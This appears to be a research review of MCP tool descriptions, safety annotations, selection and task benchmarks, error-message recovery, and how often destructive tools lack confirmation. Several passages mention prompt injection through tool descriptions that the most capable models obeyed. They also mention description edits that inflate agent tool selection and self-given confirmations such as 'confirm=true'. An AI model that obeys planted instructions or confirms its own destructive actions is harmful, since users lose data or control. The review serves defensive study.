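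The ranking found about four times as many changes as a random selection of the same size would have. Its main weakness was a lack of history, since only 5% of servers had changed their description in the 44-day training period and the ranking had no useful information about the rest.

Bharti recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with the result of each check. If the description changes, its hash will almost certainly change too, and the server needs a new check. This would require about 39 new checks a day. Bharti also recommends rechecking the whole registry regularly, which would take about 2,700 checks a day on a weekly schedule or 630 on a monthly one.

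Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner, found that 747 of 18,543 verdicts in the scanner's records applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 368 cases, the author had changed the text after the scanner checked it. In the other 379, the verdict was outdated from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A recent check date therefore does not guarantee that the scanner read the current text.

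### How an accurate description becomes false

A hash of the description detects changes to the text but not to the code. Suppose a user carefully reviews and approves a tool called `export_report`, which is described as "Saves the monthly report as a PDF" and does exactly that. In the next version, the author makes the tool also email the PDF to everyone on a mailing list, but doesn't update the description. The name, schema and hash stay the same too, but the next call sends emails that the user never agreed to.

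The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time without the user installing anything. A server on the user's own computer can also change if the host downloads the latest version each time it starts. Requiring a specific version prevents this, but some packages let the libraries they depend on change between installations. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 2.8% of scanned servers have dependencies without a fixed or verified version. An outside service can also change how it handles requests while the code on the user's computer stays the same.

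New tools create a different gap between what the user approved and what the agent can call. Bharti followed 861 servers whose registry descriptions include a tool count and recorded 248 increases and 17 decreases. One server went from eight tools to 27 in a single day. Nobody checked these counts against the real tool lists. If that server's counts were correct, a user who had reviewed all eight original tools would not have seen the other 19.

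Neither registry study measured how often a tool's code changes while its description stays the same. The registry entry never changed for about 75% of the servers that Bharti followed for at least ten intervals between snapshots, but their tools could still have changed. For open-source servers, researchers could estimate how often this happens by running a detector like DCIChecker on successive releases and counting the tools that go from consistent to inconsistent. They would need to check a sample by hand, because when most tools stay the same, even a small error rate could produce many false reports of change. For a remote server with private code, they could only call the tool repeatedly in a test account and watch for new effects.

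## Counting safety labels and warnings

Annotations are easier to count than defects in a description because a program can read them from a server's tool list without judging wording. Authors can also use them to disclose side effects that the description leaves out. But a count measures only how often authors or their software filled in a field, not whether the labels are true.

### The July 2026 census

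Trofimov and Novikov recorded the four annotations on 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in the official registry, using a snapshot from 27 July 2026. They requested the tool lists without logging in, even where the registry entry mentioned a login. Another 4,318 servers failed to connect, 74 timed out and four had no tools. No server that responded refused the request for lack of credentials, but the researchers did not sort the failed connections by cause, so some of those servers may have required a login.

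The census records each annotation as true, false or omitted. The Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# toolkit makes the same distinction. By default, an omitted value is treated as false for the read-only and idempotent labels and as true for the destructive and open-world labels.

Suppose a tool adds comments to a document, and its author sets `destructiveHint` to false. A host that trusts the server can skip the warning before each call. If the author omits the field, the host should assume that the tool may destroy data.

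A survey that doesn't separate missing labels from explicit ones would get very different results depending on how it fills in the missing values. In the census, 3.1% of tools are labelled destructive and 26.0% have no annotations. Replacing missing values with the protocol's defaults would count both groups, at least 29.1% of tools, as destructive. Storing missing values as false would count the unlabelled tools as explicitly declared non-destructive.

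### How one publisher changes the result

A single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 1,274 of the servers and 44,227 of the tools. All of its tools have all four annotations, so removing them leaves the number of unlabelled tools unchanged at about 25,530 but greatly reduces the total:

- With Pipeworx: 25,530 / 98,291 ≈ 26.0%
- Without Pipeworx: 25,530 / (98,291 − 44,227) = 25,530 / 54,064 ≈ 47.2%

The other results change by different amounts.

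| Share of tools | All servers | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---:|---:|
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Destructive label that applies to the tool | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 26.0% figure describes the tools that the responding servers list. The 47.2% figure is a better guide to how often authors label their tools, because the 26.0% figure counts one company's practice 44,227 times. A survey could also average the publishers' unlabelled shares, which would give every publisher equal weight.

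Pipeworx also repeats many of its tools across servers. Glama's listing for the Pipeworx Formula 1 server shows 48 tools, but only four concern Formula 1. The rest belong to a general catalogue for tasks such as looking up companies and comparing betting markets. Drio's *mhw MCP server* lists 26 of these general tools on a Pipeworx server for the video game Monster Hunter: World. If all 1,274 Pipeworx servers offered those 26 tools, these tools would account for 33,124 of the publisher's 44,227 entries.

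Pipeworx may not have labelled its tools from the start. According to an automated review in Glama's *httpcat* listing, which covers another Pipeworx server, shared tools such as `ask_pipeworx` have no annotations. The listing has no date, but it is probably older than the Formula 1 listing because it describes a catalogue of just over 300 data sources, compared with 1,863. If the census had included the same tools before Pipeworx labelled them, the unlabelled share would have been 71.0%, so one publisher's update could have changed the result by 45 percentage points.

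### When a destructive label applies

The `destructiveHint` label matters only for tools that make changes. Setting it to false on a read-only search tool adds no information, because a read-only tool does not delete anything.

The destructive field appears much more informative than it is, mainly because most tools with a value for it are also labelled read-only, which makes the value irrelevant. In the census, 65.8% of tools have a value for the field, but 52.8% of all tools have a value and are also labelled read-only. The remaining 12.9% (after rounding) have a destructive label that applies, with 3.1% labelled destructive and 9.8% labelled as making changes without destroying anything.

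The last two rows of the table barely change when Pipeworx is removed, but the underlying counts depend heavily on it. The percentages imply that Pipeworx supplied about 6,350 of the 12,700 tools with an applicable label (five per server) and about 1,320 of the 3,050 tools labelled destructive (one per server).

Five of the general tools in Drio's listing obviously affect stored data or send something to the publisher: `subscribe`, `unsubscribe`, `remember`, `forget` and `pipeworx_feedback`. Only `forget`, which deletes one of the agent's own saved memories, is clearly destructive. The listing does not show the tools' labels, but the numbers fit this explanation. If it is correct, about four in ten of the destructive labels in the census belong to copies of `forget`.

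The 3.1% figure also doesn't measure how many tools are destructive. An author can reasonably leave `destructiveHint` blank on a tool that deletes files, because the field defaults to true. Model Context Protocol's advice to authors includes setting it to false for tools that only add things, but not setting it to true for the others. Researchers have to read the code, as Yao and colleagues did, to find out how many destructive tools lack a label.

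### Labels that software fills in

A value in an annotation field does not show that anyone considered the tool's behaviour. In an example from the documentation for PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, the tool's author marks it as read-only and non-destructive and sets no other annotations. The definition the server sends has all four annotations, because the toolkit adds false for idempotent and true for open-world. A census would record four explicit values, although the author chose only two.

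These added values match the protocol's defaults, so a host would treat the tool the same way without them. Other software adds values that make a tool appear safer. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* sets the defaults for a library of scientific tools. It labels each tool read-only and non-destructive unless the library has a different setting for that tool, its type or its category. According to a comment in the code, most of the tools query databases.

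The read-only default may be correct for nearly all of the library's tools, and the library labels its Python code executor as destructive. But if a developer added a tool that deleted saved results and forgot to change its settings, the library would label it read-only. A host that relied on the label might then run the tool without asking the user, although it would have been cautious with an unlabelled one.

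Labels from a shared rule can also reflect careful work. According to StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), a changelog entry from July, the company now labels all its tools based on a separate record of whether each action reads or writes data. Their reliability depends on that record and on the rule that converts it into labels. Under Yao and colleagues' guide for reading code, a destructive label counts even if the author set it through a shared constant or a lookup table. An author might define one set of labels for deletion tools and apply it only to those tools.

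Repeated labels across a server's tools are only a weak sign that nobody thought about the labels. In the census, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one annotation use more than one combination of values. On the median server with annotations, the most common combination covers 79.4% of the tools. Authors may be distinguishing between tools that read and tools that write.

Pipeworx may also have affected these two figures, since about 80% of its tools appear to share one combination. The census does not report the figures without Pipeworx. Trofimov and Novikov do not infer authors' intentions from the values. The code can show where a label came from, but even a carefully chosen label may be wrong.

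### Why other samples have fewer labels

Two other surveys found a larger share of unlabelled tools than the census did.

| Sample | Date of data | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Remote registry servers | July 2026 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same servers without Pipeworx | July 2026 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random local npm servers | August 2026 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked local servers | Before the random draw | 200 | 41.5% |
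| 100 popular GitHub servers | Probably late 2025 or early 2026 | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The random and hand-picked samples come from Afsar, who found that servers had labels on either all of their tools or none. Of the 194 randomly drawn servers with tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. Since no server in this sample was partly labelled, the true share of such servers is probably below about 1.5%. However, Afsar found four partly labelled servers among 214 in an earlier, unpublished run, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

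This pattern suggests that the decision to use annotations is usually made for a whole server, by its author or by the software that builds the tool definitions. It is consistent with the varied combinations in the census, because a server can label every tool and still give `search_notes` and `delete_note` different values.

The percentages for tools are less certain than you would expect from the sample sizes. Afsar's largest server has 300 tools, so a different decision by its author about labels would move the 58.8% figure by almost 11 percentage points. Among servers, 62.9% have no labels, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 69%.

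Afsar attributes the lower figure in the hand-picked set to the reference servers in it, which tend to have annotations. That is plausible, but the set's 200 tools came from only 16 working servers. A single server with 35 tools could account for the whole 17.3-point gap between the two samples.

The difference between Afsar's random sample and the census without Pipeworx is smaller, at 11.6 points. The samples were taken only about a month apart, so server type is a more likely explanation than the date. Afsar's servers run on users' computers, while those in the census are remote. The operator of a remote server can add labels for all users at once, whereas an abandoned npm package keeps its old definitions. Neither survey tested this explanation.

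*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports the lowest rate of labelling, with annotations on only 325 of its 1,856 tools (17.5%). The share with safety labels may be slightly lower, because the study checks only whether the annotations field is present, and that field can also contain a display title.

Popularity did not guarantee good labelling in this sample, although timing may explain part of the low rate. The protocol introduced annotations in March 2025, so popular projects that started earlier would have had to add them later. The paper gives no collection date for the tools, but its vulnerability search took place in February 2026. Some of the tools use a field for long-running tasks, which the protocol introduced in November 2025. The data therefore probably predate both the census and StackOne's decision to label all of its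 tools.

The sample also excludes projects that generate their tool definitions at run time, which may have removed some servers whose software adds labels automatically. None of these surveys compared the annotations on the same servers at two dates, so their results cannot show how much of the difference comes from wider use of annotations and how much from the choice of servers.

Tool authors may also have had little reason to add labels. When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reviewed the use of annotations in March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in approval prompts. Some clients used the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, but developers of autonomous agents often saw confirmations as an obstacle and relied on isolated environments instead.

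### Warnings in descriptions

Authors can also put safety information in a tool's description or parameter notes. The study of popular GitHub servers sorted these texts into four levels and counted each tool once for its description and once for its parameter notes.

| Level | What the text contains | Descriptions | Average length | Parameter notes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty | Nothing informative | 1 (0.05%) | 0 tokens | 180 (9.70%) |
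| Basic | Only the basic function | 1,210 (65.19%) | 15 tokens | 209 (11.26%) |
| With constraints | Input requirements or limits on use | 515 (27.75%) | 97 tokens | 1,433 (77.21%) |
| Security-aware | Security restrictions, advice on preventing misuse or access limits | 130 (7.00%) | 264 tokens | 34 (1.83%) |

Parameter notes are much more likely than descriptions to include constraints, which makes sense because a note is a natural place to give a date format or a maximum value. But only 34 tools have security guidance in these notes. At most 164 tools, or 8.8%, have security guidance in either their notes or their description.

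The paper uses the Markdownify server's `webpage-to-markdown` tool to illustrate what is missing. The tool's description is "Convert a webpage to markdown", and the note on its `url` parameter identifies it only as the address of the page to convert. An early version of the code did not check where an address led, so an attacker could trick an agent into fetching pages from the server's private network. A security-aware description might have included an instruction to refuse private addresses, although a check in the code would be more dependable.

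Some tools, such as one that returns the current time, have little potential for misuse and need no warning, so the 7.00% figure doesn't measure how many of the necessary warnings were written. The study's breakdown by function gives a rough idea of how many are missing. Database access, file access and terminal commands together account for 18.2% of the tools, or about 338. Even if all 130 security-aware descriptions belonged to this group, about 62% of the tools in it would have no security guidance in their descriptions.

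Security-aware descriptions are about 18 times as long as basic ones on average, a difference of about 250 tokens. This is probably because authors who think about misuse also explain other things in detail, since a warning like "Do not use with private network addresses" takes only a few words. Hasan and colleagues similarly found that descriptions that did well on one component often did well on the rest.

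The levels also don't make clear how to classify warnings about ordinary side effects. Pipeworx's `ai_visibility_check` asks language models what they know about a brand. Glama lists it as read-only and idempotent, but its description warns that users who supply their own Anthropic key pay for those calls. That warning matters to an agent deciding whether to repeat a call, but it does not clearly fit the study's definition of security guidance. A statement that deletion is permanent could be equally hard to classify. A survey of side-effect warnings would need a separate category for them and would have to check the code to see which tools need a warning.

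## Testing how descriptions change what agents do

Counting missing warnings and unexplained parameters does not show whether these omissions change an agent's behaviour. Ordinary software tests don't show it either because, as Tiwari points out, a tester who calls a tool directly has already made the choice that a model would have to make.

Researchers have used two experimental designs to test how descriptions affect agents. In a selection test, they offer a model several tools that do the same job, change the descriptions but not the code, and record which tool the model calls. In a task test, they rewrite the descriptions, have an agent complete whole tasks, and check the results. A selection test needs only one model response per trial, so it is cheap and can isolate the effect of a single change. A task test is closer to what users care about but costs far more. Hasan and colleagues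 estimate that running their benchmark once with one model uses 200 to 300 million tokens and costs $75 to $600.

### Selection tests with random tool names

Wang and colleagues ran two selection tests with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They started a new session for each request so that earlier choices could not influence later ones. They also replaced every tool's name with a random identifier, so the model could not use the names as clues, as it usually can.

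The first test covered ten types of server. For each type, a language model wrote descriptions that did well or badly on one of the four dimensions in Wang and colleagues' taxonomy, while the code stayed the same. The researchers then generated 100 requests per server, 1,000 in total, at ten levels of detail. The requests ranged from "Read file" to one that included the full path of a configuration file and the settings to check.

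| Dimension | Good version chosen | Poor version chosen | Difference in points | With short requests | With detailed requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Stating what the tool does and when to call it (functionality) had the largest effect overall. It mattered most when the request was short and gave the model little other information. With detailed requests, accuracy had the largest effect, and completeness mattered more than twice as much as it did with short ones.

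The percentages are low because several versions competed for each request. The paper does not give the number of competing versions, but the eight overall shares add up to 89.4%. That would be consistent with the model seeing all eight versions each time and calling none of them in the remaining trials. An even split would then give each version about 11%.

The effect of conciseness is too small to distinguish from chance. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, but a standard chi-squared test on 10.6% and 9.1% of 1,000 requests gives about 0.26.

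The model also never saw the code, so it could not check which descriptions were accurate. It may have preferred the accurate versions because they gave specific details about parameters. A false description with equally specific details might have done as well.

For the second test, Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers. The servers in each group had equivalent functions, such as file access, calendars or databases. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet all four standards and left the other four alone. Across 1,000 requests, GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% that random choice would give. The share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

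The 20% baseline is theoretical. The paper does not report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewrite, so part of the 72% could reflect an existing preference for them. It also does not report whether the researchers varied the order of the servers, and later tests showed that order alone can decide the outcome. The advantage also depends on competitors leaving their descriptions unchanged. If all five server authors improved their descriptions equally, the average share would return to 20%.

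### What selection does not show

When five servers do the same job, any of them is a correct choice. The 72% therefore measures the model's preference and does not show that the model would have made mistakes with the original descriptions. The test also recorded only which server the model chose. It did not check whether the model filled in the arguments correctly, the task succeeded or the call had unwanted effects.

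Suppose two tools archive a folder, and one also deletes the original files, but its description doesn't mention this. If that description is otherwise the clearer of the two, the model will probably choose that tool more often. Researchers who measured only selection would count this as evidence of a good description.

Tool authors can also get agents to choose their tools more often without improving the tools or their descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description drastically increase a tool's use when it competes with alternatives. A later paper puts the increase at more than tenfold. Frequent use by agents is therefore weak evidence that a tool's description is good, and no evidence that the tool is safe.

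### Selection tests on 2026 models

In the later paper, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five newer models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They offered each model two, three or five tools that differed in one field (the server name, tool name, description or input schema). The tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub.

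The researchers rotated the order of the tools and used a conditional logit model to separate the effect of the text from the effect of position. The probability that the model chooses tool *i* is:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the tool has the first version of the field and 0 if it has the second, β is the effect of the first version, and γᵢ is the effect of position *i*. Between two tools in positions with equal effects, the first version multiplies the odds of selection by e^β.

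One version of each description stated only the tool's function, and the other also explained its parameters or return values. With three tools to choose from, the fuller version clearly increased selection in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task and had no clear effect in the other nine. The median of the 21 clear effects was 1.72 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 5.6. Clear effects of the input schema had a median size of 3.82, a factor of about 46 in the odds. Tool names had a clear effect in only six cases.

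Even small schema changes affected which tool the models chose. In the email task, renaming the parameter `to` as `recipient_id` cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10% when it competed with an otherwise identical tool. Renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The models may have read `recipient_id` as a request for an internal code instead of an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanatory note on the parameter, which suggests a note can correct a misleading name.

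Some of these preferences were useful. When a request involved sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a `cc` parameter, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

When the tools were similar, though, the models often chose the first one. In the order task with two tools, all five models chose the first in at least 92% of trials when only the names differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first, even when the second had the fuller description. Position mattered less when the tools differed in all four fields, as competing tools usually do in practice.

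These results support Wang and colleagues' finding that agents more often call tools with fuller descriptions, but they show that tests of tool selection have to vary the order in which tools are listed. However, Li and colleagues did not run any tools, and they turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to a minimum. A model that reasons at length before choosing might depend less on position.

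Wording can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested three descriptions of the same tool on small open models. On graph problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on the description. Llama 3.1 8B varied less, from 79% to 87%. A researcher who tested only one wording could easily mistake its effect for a difference between the models.

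### Rewriting descriptions with the help of real calls

Hasan and colleagues tested whether better descriptions help agents complete tasks, not only select tools. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, with 202 tools on 18 servers. Programs check the results of each task against known answers or live data. Each task has 3.3 checks on average and succeeds only if it passes all of them.

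They rewrote the descriptions in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini drafted a fuller text from the original description and input schema. It followed the rubric the researchers had used to score descriptions but did not write any examples, because it might have invented them.
2. The researchers wrote at least two tasks for each tool, one that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing. They ran these tasks through Claude Desktop, a chat application that supports MCP, and saved the requests and responses.
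3. GPT-4.1 mini used these records to write the final text, including examples and limitations that came from real calls.

One task for a stock-price tool was to get a month of Salesforce prices, and another was to get prices for a single day. The single-day request returned nothing because the tool needs different start and end dates. An author who tests only successful calls could easily miss that limit.

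The rewritten descriptions had a median score of at least 4.7 out of 5 on every component of the rubric. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them and was also one of the three judges, so the scores are weak evidence of quality and the task results are a better test.

### Gains and regressions

The agents ran on four models from 2025. Hasan and colleagues tested the original descriptions themselves only with Qwen3-Next. For the other three models, they took the baselines from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe, because rerunning them would have been too expensive.

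| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after | Change in steps | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.24 | 8.08 | +54% | Earlier paper |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.78 | 14.06 | +81% | Earlier paper |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.33 | 14.79 | +102% | Earlier paper |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.46 | 6.97 | −26% | New run |

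The headline gain of 5.85 percentage points is the median of the four models' gains, which range from 0.6 points for GLM-4.5 to 11.3 for GPT-4.1. When the results are also split by area, the median change is smaller, at 2.57 points across the 23 combinations of model and area that ran. Of these, 13 improved, four got worse and six stayed the same. One other combination could not run.

Some of the published totals also don't match the results by area. Recalculating the totals for all four models from those results, leaving out the area where GLM-4.5 could not run, gives a median gain of about 6.7 points. The error is small and does not change the conclusion.

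The four regressions, which the paper reports as 16.67% of cases, are less worrying than they sound. Judging by the percentages, three of them involved a single task each, all with Qwen3-Coder. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved ten web-search tasks instead of 15. But the researchers had to use a different search server from the original benchmark's, so the new descriptions may not be responsible. Qwen3-Next, which used the same search server before and after, had no regressions in any area.

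The improvement in finance is more convincing. With the new descriptions, each of the four models solved between six and 13 more of the 40 finance tasks. The paper had results for Qwen3-Next on each task under both sets of descriptions, and a paired test across the whole benchmark gave a p-value of 0.02. That is reasonable evidence of a real gain for this model, but it cannot confirm the median across all four.

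The checks mainly measure whether the agent produced the right result. An agent that completed a task but also made an unnecessary change would pass unless a check covered that change, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the agent became safer.

### Why the step count is uncertain

Hasan and colleagues also report that better descriptions increased the number of steps by 67.46%. This figure is the median of the changes for the four models:

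(54.20% + 80.72%) / 2 = 67.46%

Despite the median increase, Qwen3-Next took about a quarter fewer steps. It is also the only model whose baseline the researchers ran themselves. For the other three, some of the increase could come from differences between their setup and the original one. The paper reports that the increase was statistically significant for three models, but the researchers had no task-by-task baselines for GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder or GLM-4.5, and the paper does not explain how they tested for significance in those models.

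Qwen3-Next also received shorter descriptions. It has a smaller context window, so its new descriptions contained only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, while the other models also received parameter explanations and, in most areas, examples. The shorter descriptions may be why Qwen3-Next took fewer steps, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the baseline.

Extra steps can be useful. With the new descriptions, the average share of checks passed rose by 4 to 6 points for all four models. In one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8. The benchmark limits the number of steps, so some agents may have run out before finishing.

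Tiwari's August post gives the same figures for the gain, the regressions and the steps, so the paper's May revision probably left them unchanged.

### Removing parts of the new descriptions

To find out which components helped, Hasan and colleagues tested shorter versions of the new descriptions on five combinations of model and area. Every version kept the statement of purpose. The table gives success rates, with the original descriptions in the first row.

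| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Maps, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Full rewrite | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Full rewrite without examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
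| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No version of the descriptions was best in every domain. In finance, agents solved 27 tasks with just the purpose and guidelines, and 23 with the full rewrite. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included a practical instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, while the limitations section contained a confusing remark about an unresolved contradiction. Automatic rewriting can add unhelpful text as well as useful facts, even when it draws on real tool calls.

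Explaining parameters did little for success in finance, where the version with only purpose and parameters scored 40%, the same as the original descriptions. Li and colleagues found that models are more likely to call a tool when its parameters are explained, so a description that leads a model to choose a tool does not necessarily help it finish the task. Parameter explanations may also add less in a task test because the agent already has the input schema.

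Many of the differences are too small to interpret. In 3D design, the full rewrite and the best version differ by one task out of 19. Across all five combinations, the best shorter versions solved 61 of 192 tasks and the full rewrites solved 57. Some of that advantage is probably luck, because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results.

Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant loss from removing examples, but with only 19 to 55 tasks in each area, the tests could easily miss a moderate loss. In web search, removing examples lowered the number of solved tasks from ten to seven.

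Tests on newer open models also suggest that very short descriptions cause problems. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) compared comprehensive and minimal descriptions on seven models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. With minimal descriptions, all seven had a higher TFR, which is apparently the share of tool calls that fail. For the largest Gemma 4 model, it rose from 3.1% to 8.1%. The paper's two other measures sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

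### Error messages and current models

The most detailed evidence on current frontier models comes from error messages, which, like tool descriptions, are written by a tool's author and read by an agent. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) collects 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 contain instructions on what to do next, and about half of those instructions are right only under conditions the server cannot check, such as whether the reader can open a terminal. Many agents can't, because they can only call the server's tools.

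To test the effect, Xu and Wu replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and made one tool call fail. They created 168 of these situations, covering seven kinds of failure, and continued each one with six different error texts. Five OpenAI models attempted each version three times, for 15,120 trials in total. They counted the agent as having recovered if the task's data ended up in the correct state.

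In one kind of failure, the agent's login had expired. The agent could recover by calling the login tool with credentials it had used earlier in the conversation. One error message stated only the cause. Another added an instruction, copied from a real server, to run a terminal command, which these agents could not do. A third named the login tool instead.

| Model | Cause only | With terminal command | Loss in points | With login tool named |
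|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 | 88% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, almost always stopped when the message mentioned the terminal command. In 48 of its 68 trials without a repair, it left the problem to the user, for example by asking them to sign in. Xu and Wu connect this with guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic that describes their newest models as giving more weight to written instructions. A model that follows the text closely may skip a repair that an older model would try.

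The loss does not depend on capability alone, since GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, lost more than GPT-5.5. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 24 situations for this kind of failure. GPT-6 Astra clearly lost more than GPT-5.5, but the size of the gap is uncertain: the estimate is 51 points, with a 95% interval of 29 to 72.

The situation may also be uncommon. In the survey, 62 error messages about credentials included instructions to use a terminal, a web page or a configuration file. Only 12 of these messages, from five servers, concerned a problem that one of the server's own tools could fix. This also shows why the wording of an error is a poor guide to whether an agent can recover. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) classifies messages containing "Unauthorized" as unrecoverable, but an agent with a login tool and valid credentials could often continue.

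Messages about rate limits had an even larger effect. When the text added only "Wait before retrying.", the agents recovered in 6% of trials on average. When it told them to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%. With the bare notice "Operation failed.", they recovered in 59%, probably because many agents tried again. The test did not enforce a waiting time, so repeating the call always worked. On a real server, an immediate retry might fail again.

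The text made almost no difference when the agent's call was at fault, as with a missing argument or a number in the wrong format. In those cases, the agent could see from its call what to change, and recovery stayed within four points of the result for "Operation failed."

### What the error-message results imply for descriptions

Xu and Wu changed the error messages, not the tool descriptions, so their results do not show that poor descriptions harm newer models more than older ones. An agent sees an error message when it is stuck, and the message often includes instructions for what to do next, whereas a description is one of many texts the agent reads before it starts and may contain no instructions.

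The results are evidence against the assumption that more capable models will compensate for badly written tool descriptions. If a description includes an instruction that suits only developers, such as checking a setting on a web page before each call, a model like GPT-6 Astra might stop where an older one would continue. Xu and Wu cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which the most capable models most reliably followed instructions that attackers had planted in tool descriptions. Following descriptions closely could therefore make both honest warnings and malicious instructions more effective.

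The agents usually corrected their own faulty calls regardless of what the message contained, so descriptions may matter most for side effects, which an agent cannot detect from its call. None of these experiments tested this directly.

Stopping is also not always a failure. Xu and Wu counted a trial as unsuccessful if the agent asked the user to sign in instead of reusing earlier credentials, but some users would prefer to be asked. When a tool moves money or deletes data, an agent that stops at an unclear instruction may do less harm than one that works around it.

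## Judging risk when the description is the only evidence

Before each tool call, an agent and its host must decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or stop. The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, but it does not explain how to recognise one. Often the only evidence is the tool's definition, which may contain a warning, a safe label or neither. The strength of this evidence depends on how often destructive tools carry warnings and how often harmless tools do.

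### How many destructive tools carry a warning

Yao and colleagues estimated this from source code in November 2026. Through the official registry, they found 17,554 public, original and unarchived GitHub repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They selected the 200 with the most stars and another 800 at random.

A program found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools and gave them separately to two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model read the code and decided whether the tool was destructive and what confirmation it required. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on the confirmation required in 95%. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, re-read the code where they disagreed. In the end, 269 of the 366 tools were classified as destructive.

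The program missed many destructive tools, so the two models also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories. The estimates below include the tools the models added. Each randomly drawn repository counts about 22 times as much as one of the 200 popular ones, because it represents more of the registry.

| Protection on the server's side | Share of destructive tools | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
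| No confirmation and no destructive label | 70% | 43–88% |
| A destructive label only | 20% | 6.1–44% |
| A confirmation that the model can give itself, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host cannot relay it | 0.2% | Not given |
| A refusal unless a person has approved | 0.5% | Not given |

The first two rows add up to 90%, with an interval of 82% to 95%, which is much more certain than the 70%. Most of the overlooked tools had no confirmation, but whether they had a label depended on the habits of a few authors. One author who labels a large server can move dozens of tools from the first row to the second.

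Two people checked 60 of the coded tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. They disagreed about destructiveness for five of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five, the models had been too strict, for example by treating a project rename as destructive. Correcting for this would reduce the number of tools coded as destructive by about 12%.

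### Searching for risky words

The program that flagged tools used a simple rule, similar to one a host could use. It flagged a tool if its name included a verb such as "delete", "send" or "deploy", unless the name began with a reading verb such as "get". It also flagged tools with a destructive label, a description that called the action permanent, or code that asked for confirmation. A host cannot see the code, so the program had slightly more evidence than a host would.

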